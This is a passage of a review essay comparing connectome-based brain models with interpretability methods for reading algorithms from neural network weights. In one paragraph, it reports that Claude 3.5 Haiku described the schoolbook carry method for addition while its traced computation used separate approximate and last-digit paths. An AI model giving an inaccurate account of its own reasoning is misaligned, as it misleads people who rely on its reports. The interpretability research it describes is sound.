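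The maps called "complete" also have gaps. Bates and colleagues have linked the sending side of 74% of detected synapses to an identified cell, but the receiving side of only 23%, and both sides of 18%. The relative numbers of synapses between matched cell types still agree well with earlier maps, which suggests the gaps don't greatly distort the overall pattern of connections.

HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* first presented the male fly's map in October 2025, and the journal *Cell* published the study in September 2026. The map contains 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Because the comparison uses only one fly of each sex, it is hard to tell whether a difference between the maps comes from sex or from individual variation. IBTimes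 Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* mentions a neuron from the female map that is missing on one side of the male's brain, and reports that researchers expect to need dozens more maps to measure normal variation.

### The fly's compass

Wiring matches computation most clearly in the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Long before anyone could trace such a circuit, theorists proposed a model called the ring attractor to explain cells in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction. In the model, neurons are arranged in a ring by the direction they represent. They excite neurons for similar directions and inhibit neurons for opposite ones, so only one "bump" of activity persists, and its position on the ring represents the heading.

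The line attractor's arithmetic carries over to the ring. Take eight linear units at angles θᵢ of 0°, 45°, and so on up to 315°, with weights

Wᵢⱼ = (2/8)·cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Neighbours then excite one another with a weight of 0.18, and opposite units inhibit one another with a weight of 0.25. If the activity is a bump centred on the angle ψ, so that hⱼ = cos(θⱼ − ψ), the recurrent input to unit i is

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ = cos(θᵢ − ψ)

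This is the same bump, so the feedback exactly replaces the activity that leaks away. This holds for any ψ, including angles that fall between units. In this linear version a bump of any height persists, but a suitable nonlinearity can hold the height at a fixed value.

A compass also has to move its bump when the body turns. One way to do this is to copy the bump back onto the ring one step to the left and one step to the right. The bump stays where it is while the two copies are equally strong. If a turn strengthens one copy, the bump moves toward that copy.

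Neuroscientists saw such a bump when they imaged neurons in tethered flies that walked or flew in virtual reality. The bump moved around a structure called the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. It remained when the researchers removed the visual cue, and it kept moving as the fly walked in the dark.

Pisokas (2021), in *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, worked out a wiring diagram for four types of neuron in this circuit. The ellipsoid body has eight sectors. E-PG neurons carry activity from each sector to matching segments of another structure, the protocerebral bridge, and P-EG neurons carry it back to the same sector. P-EN neurons carry it back one sector to either side, so those from segment 3 reach sectors 2 and 4. The P-EN neurons on the two sides of the brain may receive different turning signals, which the steering mechanism requires. Delta7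 neurons supply the inhibition. Pisokas then merged neurons that did the same job, which left a ring with eight repeating parts.

The match isn't exact, because each Delta7 neuron inhibits all the others, while the classic model concentrates inhibition on the far side of the ring. Pisokas also assumed that neurons were connected wherever their branches overlapped, and used the recorded bumps to help decide which neurons to merge. So researchers didn't find the compass from the wiring alone. They already had a theory of what to look for and recordings that showed where to look.

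In other cases the wiring came first. Kyllmann and Keesey describe the visual neurons called Dm3, which researchers had divided into two subtypes by shape. Sorting them by their connections revealed a third, and showed that each subtype lines up with a different axis of the fly's eye. This suggested a circuit for detecting shapes, and recordings later confirmed that function. In the nerve cord, the map showed eight neurons making synapses onto the giant fibre neurons, which trigger escape. When researchers activated the eight neurons, the giant fibres became more excitable, as the wiring had suggested. The same approach has helped researchers study walking. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports two candidate circuits in the nerve cord that can produce a rhythm by themselves, one with just three neurons.

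These predictions identify which neurons affect which others and roughly what function those effects serve. Predicting how thousands of neurons respond over time is harder because it depends on connection strengths and time constants, which are missing from the wiring diagram.

### A motion detector with 734 unknowns

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to fill in the missing numbers by training. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring came from partial maps, and the researchers assumed that it repeats in the same way across 721 columns, which correspond to the facets of the eye. The voltage V of each neuron follows

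τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼαᵢⱼnᵢⱼ·relu(Vⱼ) + vᵢ + eᵢ

The connectome gives nᵢⱼ, the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The sign sᵢⱼ comes from data on transmitters and receptors, and eᵢ is the input from light. The unknowns are the time constant τᵢ, the resting voltage vᵢ and the strength αᵢⱼ of a single synapse. All neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types share a synapse strength. This leaves 734 numbers to find, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

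Lappalainen and colleagues set these numbers by training the model to estimate the direction and speed of motion across the image in film clips, without using any neural recordings. A second network turned the activity of the model neurons into the estimate, but it received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. In the digital sphinx, by contrast, the trained translator could have done most of the computation.

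The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that did the task best with results from 26 published studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases (ON) and others when it decreases (OFF). Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the model's cell types. The median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The models also reproduced the behaviour of the fly's best-known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 neurons. T4 neurons responded to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, while the cells that provide their input had no preferred direction, as in real flies. In the model, T4 detects direction by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point, which also agrees with recordings.

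One clear failure was Tm4, a cell that sends input to T5. When a small spot brightened, Tm4's voltage rose in the model, but it falls in the fly.

Lappalainen and colleagues then took away parts of the information to see which parts mattered:

| What the model had | ON or OFF preference | Whether T4 and T5 are selective for direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Good | Good | Good |
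| Full wiring, random values for the unknowns | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Signs and individual connections, but no synapse counts, with training | Good | Good | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The ON and OFF preferences are the easiest part of the result to get right because they depend mostly on the signs of the connections. Each inhibitory connection on the way from the eye tends to reverse the response to light. Getting the direction preferences right is more impressive because it required both the wiring and the training.

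Even with both, only some of the 50 trained models reproduced the preference of real T4c neurons for upward motion. In the others, T4c neurons preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two cells that inhibit T4, had swapped their ON and OFF preferences. So models with the same wiring and almost the same performance can respond to motion in opposite ways. But selecting only the models with the correct T4c response also yielded the correct ON and OFF preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, without any recordings from those cells.

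### What a few recordings can add

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how general this is. They used a simulated network, the teacher, in place of the brain, and trained a student network that had the same wiring but had to learn the properties a connectome leaves out. Because every neuron's activity in the teacher is known, they could check the student's predictions even for neurons whose activity it wasn't trained on. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, they found that a fixed wiring diagram often permits many different dynamics, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which are correct.

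A circuit of three neurons shows why both halves of this can be true. Neurons A and B each excite C, and the map records a strength of 1 for both connections but not the neurons' gains, p and q. A responds quickly and then fades, so its activity is p early in a trial and 0.5p at the end. B builds up slowly, from 0.2q to q. C adds the two, and the task requires only that C reach 2.5 at the end.

| Gains (p, q) | C at the end of the trial | C early in the trial |
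|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| (5, 0) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three pairs of gains solve the task, and in the last case B is silent. If we record C early in the trial and find 1.4, only the first pair fits, so we can infer the activity of both A and B from C alone. We can do this because we know from the map that C's activity comes only from A and B. The recording would not have helped if A and B had risen and faded together, so its usefulness depends on which neurons experimenters record and what the animal is doing at the time.

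Sparse wiring also reduces how much a network's activity can vary once its connections are fixed. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classified handwritten digits, giving a new network the original's connections but not their strengths. When the original had 10% of its possible connections, the typical correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85. When it had 80%, the correlation was 0.38. Adding even noisy estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. This is encouraging for brains, whose wiring is sparse, but a model of a simulated network can use the right equations for the neurons and include every route by which they affect one another, which a model of a brain may not.

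### Signals that bypass the synapses

In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers have tested whether the mapped connections are the only important ones. The worm's connectome was mapped about 40 years ago, and it has so few neurons that an experimenter can activate them one at a time and watch the others. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports doing this with light in 113 worms. The team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310 of them.

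They then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the connectome, using connection signs inferred from gene expression. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly. But R² was below zero, which means the model's predictions were less accurate overall than ignoring the wiring and predicting the average response for every pair.

The mismatch could have come from wrong connection strengths and signs, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements without allowing new connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. They also tested mutant worms that can't properly release certain chemicals, including neuropeptides, which spread through the surrounding fluid and can reach neurons that the sender has no synapse with. The connectome predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, as we would expect if some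 of the signals it misses travel outside synapses. Some of these signals acted in less than a second, so models can't simply treat them as a slow background influence.

Such signals can even reverse the effect of a synapse. The sensory neuron AFD can inhibit its synaptic partner AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because it also releases a peptide.

Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment and the model rather than the connectome. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal, their responses varied between trials, and the model relied on standard assumptions about how neurons behave. The mutants' responses were also still hard to predict, so peptides can't explain all of the mismatch. But the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, which suggests the atlas captures real influences that the connectome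 misses.

Simulations still often leave these influences out. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* grouped the worm's neurons by how they synchronised in a model based on the connectome, and the groups differed from those in the measured signals. Bates and colleagues used a linear model of signals passing through the fly's wiring to estimate how strongly each neuron influences every other. They concluded that local senses have the strongest influence on each body part. That conclusion partly depends on the model, and the mismatch in the worm is a reason to test it directly. SciTechDaily reports that the team plans to add neuropeptide information to the map.

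### Does the real wiring do better?

The random-network control that Cowley proposed for the digital sphinx also suits these models, provided that the random network resembles the real wiring in other respects. Many comparisons don't meet this condition. For example, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* reports that networks based on data from the mouse visual cortex outperformed unconstrained networks on decision tasks. But equally orderly wiring that didn't come from a mouse might have performed just as well. The mouse data set, released in 2025, combines the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) is one attempt to build recurrent networks from data of this kind.

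Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared real and random wiring more carefully, using the fly model of Lappalainen and colleagues. When both networks started from the same random values, their errors were almost the same. The real wiring had looked much better in an initial comparison, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps, but both networks had then started from values taken from a model trained on the real wiring.

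The real network still had slightly lower activity, which would save energy in a brain. Dhiman therefore tried a stricter control that replaces the connections A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B, so that every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. Against this control, the advantage in activity disappeared too.

This is good evidence that the original advantage came from an unfair comparison, but weak evidence that the fly's wiring doesn't matter. Each swap changes two connections, and Dhiman made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, so at least two thirds of the original wiring stayed the same. The networks also trained for only five or ten steps. They had to report, as two coordinates, directions spread evenly around a circle. If the error is averaged over the coordinates, as is usual, a network that always answers (0, 0) has an error of 0.5. The real and rewired networks both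 had errors of about 0.52 after five steps, so probably neither had learned anything yet.

Dhiman's test also concerns how fast a network learns, while Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring to predict the responses of particular cells. Wiring could be essential for predicting those responses even if it doesn't help a network learn faster.

In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) did not have to choose a control because they tested every possible wiring of a small network. Four neurons can be connected in 4,096 ways, not counting connections from a neuron to itself. The researchers trained each network on all 65,536 possible tasks, each of which assigns a yes or no to every pattern of four on-off inputs. Most networks could learn only a few tasks perfectly, while some learned nearly all.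 Short loops, in which two or three neurons excite or inhibit one another in a circle, helped a great deal, and some sparse networks with such loops beat denser ones without them. Wiring can therefore limit what a network can compute, but when one wiring diagram can support thousands of tasks, we cannot tell from the diagram which one the network performs.

### Working backwards from activity to wiring

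Different wiring can produce the same activity, so recordings of a brain's activity can't always replace the slow work of mapping its connections. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* found about 4,500 recurrent networks that approximated the same target activity, with varying accuracy.

Correlated activity can be actively misleading. Suppose neuron A drives both B and C, which each respond whenever A's firing moves away from its usual rate, whether up or down. B and C are not connected. If we write A's change as −1, 0 or 1, the activities are:

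| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we fit the linear model C = pA + qB to recordings of all three neurons, we get a perfect fit with p = 0 and q = 1. We would conclude that B drives C and that A has no effect on C, both of which are wrong. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error comes from using a linear model for neurons that aren't linear.

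Das and Fiete (2020) examined errors of this kind in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*. Strong feedback makes the problem worse because it causes the activity of many neurons to rise and fall together, including neurons with no direct connection. Stimulating B would expose the mistake, since C would not respond.

If the model has the right form, the inference can work very well. In *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, Yu and Huang (2025) simulated a teacher network of 200 units and trained a student with the same equations to predict the teacher's activity one step ahead. Trained on noiseless activity from every unit, the student recovered the teacher's weights almost exactly. The average strength of the weights depended on a gain g, much as in the neuron that excites itself. At g = 0.8, the teacher's activity died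 away, and the student predicted this correctly. At g = 2, the activity was chaotic, meaning that small differences grow, and the student's activity matched the teacher's for a while and then diverged.

The time for which such a prediction remains useful is roughly

T = (1/λ)·ln(δ/d)

where d is the difference after the first step, δ is the largest error we can accept, and λ is the rate at which differences grow. Making the initial difference ten times smaller adds only 2.3/λ to T, however accurate the weights already are. An almost perfect copy of a chaotic circuit would therefore soon fail to predict what a particular neuron does next, even if it reproduced the circuit's general behaviour correctly.

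## Can an artificial network's algorithm be read from its weights?

Unlike a connectome, which lacks connection strengths, an artificial network's weight file records the strength of every connection exactly. But a single weight rarely means anything on its own. To read an algorithm from the weights, researchers first have to divide them into parts whose functions they can describe.

The simplest choice of parts is the network's own units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each preferring a different orientation. These units get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight per nearby position in the image. If the two prefer similar orientations, the positive weights trace the shape of the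 curve, so short pieces of curve excite the later unit when they lie along the longer curve it detects, but the weights along the curve are negative if the two prefer opposite orientations. The fly's compass is wired similarly, with excitation between cells that have similar preferences and inhibition between those with opposite ones.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by building curve detectors with weights they set by hand. These detectors responded much like the trained ones to curves of many sizes and orientations, but performed poorly on colour and texture. The account is therefore enough to build a curve detector, but it doesn't cover everything in the trained detectors, which also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

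### A network that adds by turning

The most complete reading of a trained network's weights concerns a much simpler task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113. The network has one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 units, and it scores each of the 113 possible answers c.

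Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. It first converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. It then combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it compares the result with every candidate:

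cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, so the network doesn't need to divide by 113.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows the arithmetic. To add 7 and 8 with k = 1, turn them into angles of 210° and 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The formulas give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the sum, which is an angle of 90°, or 3 o'clock. The candidates then score as follows:

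| Candidate c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |

The middle step requires multiplication, but units combine their inputs only by adding them. Attention can multiply because it scales the activity it copies from one position by a strength that depends on other activity. Units with a curved response can also multiply approximately. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, units that roughly square their summed inputs can produce a product when their outputs are added and subtracted. In this network, attention and the 512 units each do part of the multiplication.

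With 113 hours and a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small error could change which scores highest. The network therefore adds up scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores nearly 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

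### The evidence for the clock

Much of the evidence comes directly from the weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the table that converts each number into activity has sizeable weights for only six, including the five above. Another table, which combines the weights from the last two steps, converts the activity of the 512 units into 113 scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size. Nanda and colleagues measured the units' activity along these directions and found that cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93–98% of the variance.

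For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with just one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in each unit's activity. For 44 of these units, that frequency is k = 14, and their output weights have sizeable sine and cosine components only at that frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then altered the network and measured its loss, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

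| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activity with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Replacing most of the units with formulas hardly changed the network's performance, but removing the ten directions made it worse than random guessing. Removing everything outside the account slightly improved performance. Together with the weights, these results are about as strong as evidence for an algorithm gets. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a quite different network, an image generator that learned to answer with a picture of the sum.

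### Why a language model is harder to read

The addition network was unusually well suited to reverse engineering. It does only one task and has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could record its response to all of them. The task is also periodic, which makes sines and cosines an obvious thing to look for. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work.

A language model does thousands of things and can receive more inputs than anyone could list. Nobody knows in advance which mathematical description will make its weights look simple. Each unit may also have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections. The recent evidence that most units have one main job makes this less of a problem but does not rule out superposition.

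Researchers have responded by replacing the units with learned features, by training networks whose weights are easier to read, and by splitting up the weights.

### Replacing units with features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took the first approach at Anthropic, using a network called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives, but a transcoder receives a layer's input and predicts that layer's output. It therefore imitates the computation that the layer performs. Like the autoencoder, it has a penalty that keeps most of its features inactive. In their "cross-layer" version, each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

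aˡ = f(Eˡxˡ),  ŷˡ = Σₘ Dᵐˡaᵐ

Here xˡ is the shared activity at layer l, aˡ lists the features that read it, and ŷˡ is the predicted output of the layer's units. The sum over m includes layer l and all earlier layers. E and D are tables of learned weights, and f outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold.

Substituting the features for the units produces a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same next word as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the replacement is off, so that its output matches the original's exactly. They also copy the attention pattern from the original run and hold it fixed.

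With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

If feature s has an activity of 3 and the weight from s to t is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of feature t. The total input to t is the sum of all such influences. Drawing features as points and influences as arrows gives an attribution graph for the prompt. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the points and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

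### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, as it answered "36+59=". The graph had two main paths. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for that pair of digits, which led to features for sums ending in 5. Features for the exact answer received input from both paths. The estimate of 92 is three too low, but it is close enough to identify the answer, because 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

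The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model can't go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5", for much the same reason that a single neuron can't compute an exclusive or. Suppose a feature should be active only when two digits add up to 5, and its input is a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two inputs are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so the feature will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The intermediate features solve this problem by detecting particular pairs first.

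Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the activity of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the features for a first number ending in 6 removed most of the ones-digit path's activity but hardly changed the estimate. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The paths are therefore separate, as the graph indicated, but the graph is not precise enough to predict every wrong answer.

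Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same 6-and-9 feature active in text that contains no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to predict the year. The first volume would correspond to 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs a step of addition and doesn't just respond to arithmetic problems.

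When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to add through a separate process.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did.

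Much of the loss comes from the error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best transcoder had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 22%. An error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

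The graph also doesn't explain how the model computes its attention pattern, because that pattern is held fixed. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again, a language model will predict "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention through pairs of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method that doesn't need the replacement model and identifies, from a single run, the signals that make attention link two words.

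The replacement may also reach the right output through different steps from the original. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had Copenhagen features that activated one another in a chain seven steps long. The cross-layer version merged the whole chain into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but it hides any step-by-step buildup of the signal in the original model.

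An attribution graph also depends on the activity that one prompt produced, so it isn't a reading of the weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights between features directly, which would describe the model on all prompts. Many of the strongest weights made no sense. The weight between two features depends on how far the direction one writes overlaps with the direction the other reads, and when millions of features share a space, some overlap by accident. If two such features never occur together, the weight between them has no effect. When the researchers kept only features that were active on addition problems, most of the remaining weights made sense and connected pairs of digits to the right sums.

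Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

### Training a network to have few connections

Ameisen and colleagues made an existing model readable by replacing it with a substitute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training so that the model itself would be easier to read. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading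 one concept over many units.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activity. At equal overall prediction accuracy, the circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models, which are ordinary models without the limit.

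The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first layer, one unit activates for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so the circuit accounts for less than a quarter of them.

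A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its attention layer averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later layer checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. This method should fail for long lists, because the same two brackets give a lower average in a longer text. If every opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists on the complete model, and it wrote one closing bracket where two were needed. The description read from the weights had therefore predicted an error that nobody had looked for, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

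A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but a less capable model. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

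They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one, training the two together with "bridges" that translate activity between them at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model, so they show only that the idea can work.

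The circuits in this research consist of connections that matter for a chosen task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time without first choosing a task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### Splitting the weights themselves

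Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary, dense network and keeps its own weights. It splits each table of weights W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has rank one, like the weights of the line attractor, with v corresponding to n and u to m. The pieces can outnumber the table's rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Any table can be split like this in endless ways, so the method needs a reason to prefer one. Take the table that copies two numbers unchanged. It is the sum of a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that passes on the numbers' average and a piece that passes on their differences from that average. For the input (1, 0), the outputs are:

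| Split | First piece | Second piece | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| By average and difference | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | (1, 0) |

The first split needs only one piece for this input, and the second needs both. The first split is the better description if the network's inputs are usually like (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the second is better if they are usually like (1, 1) or (1, −1). The weights alone don't determine which split is better, so the method also has to use the inputs the network receives.

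*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version of this approach that estimates how much each piece contributes to an output, keeps the most important pieces and trains them to reproduce the output alone. It argues that standard ways of factorising a table may give pieces that add up to the right weights without being simple and rarely needed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same goals with a method that needs less computation and removes random combinations of pieces.

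The choice of what to remove matters because pieces can cancel. Suppose a decomposition contains a large piece and its exact opposite. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing only one ruins the output. A decomposition tested only by removing such pieces together could contain any number of these fictitious pairs. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches during training for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unnecessary pieces, wholly or in part, and requires the output to stay intact. The pieces must also add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input.

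Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the first full language model decomposed this way. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. For the same number in use, they reproduced the model's output more accurately than transcoders trained in the standard way. They also showed less feature splitting, as one would expect, because the pieces have to add up to a fixed set of weights, whereas a transcoder can always add another specialised feature.

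The method also applies to attention layers, which attribution graphs originally took as given. Each attention layer has several "heads" that run in parallel, and researchers had usually studied them one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that pieces with a clear role typically span several heads. For example, a piece that is active for certain forms of "to be" interacts with a piece for "it" to detect phrases such as "it is".

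As a further test, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of the model's weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. Such an edit is hard to make with a transcoder, because a transcoder's features have no exact counterpart in the model's weights. The experiment is a proof of concept in a model about as large as AlexNet, far smaller than the leading language models. The researchers also acknowledge assuming that typical networks use different parts of themselves on different inputs, which a network must do to have separable mechanisms.

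## What do perturbations prove?

Researchers perturb a network when they rewrite a model's weights to see whether its behaviour changes as expected, or when they silence part of an animal's brain. Such experiments can support the claim that a behaviour depends on a part of the network, that activating the part is enough to produce the behaviour, or that the part performs a particular operation. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

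Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and its output is the larger of their activities, max(A, B). Both activities are 1 during a stimulus and 0 otherwise. Removing either part during the stimulus leaves the output at 1 because the other part is still active, but removing both takes it to 0. Removing one part at a time would therefore miss the contribution of both. Activating either part without the stimulus produces an output of 1, so each part is sufficient, though neither is necessary.

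The system that moves a monkey's eyes comes close to this. According to *Methods matter*, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, each connect directly to the brainstem circuit that drives rapid eye movements, and stimulating either one triggers such a movement. Permanent damage to either area alone causes only a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one.

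None of this tells us what operation combines A and B. Another network might add them and cap the total at 1:

| A | B | max(A, B) | A + B, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

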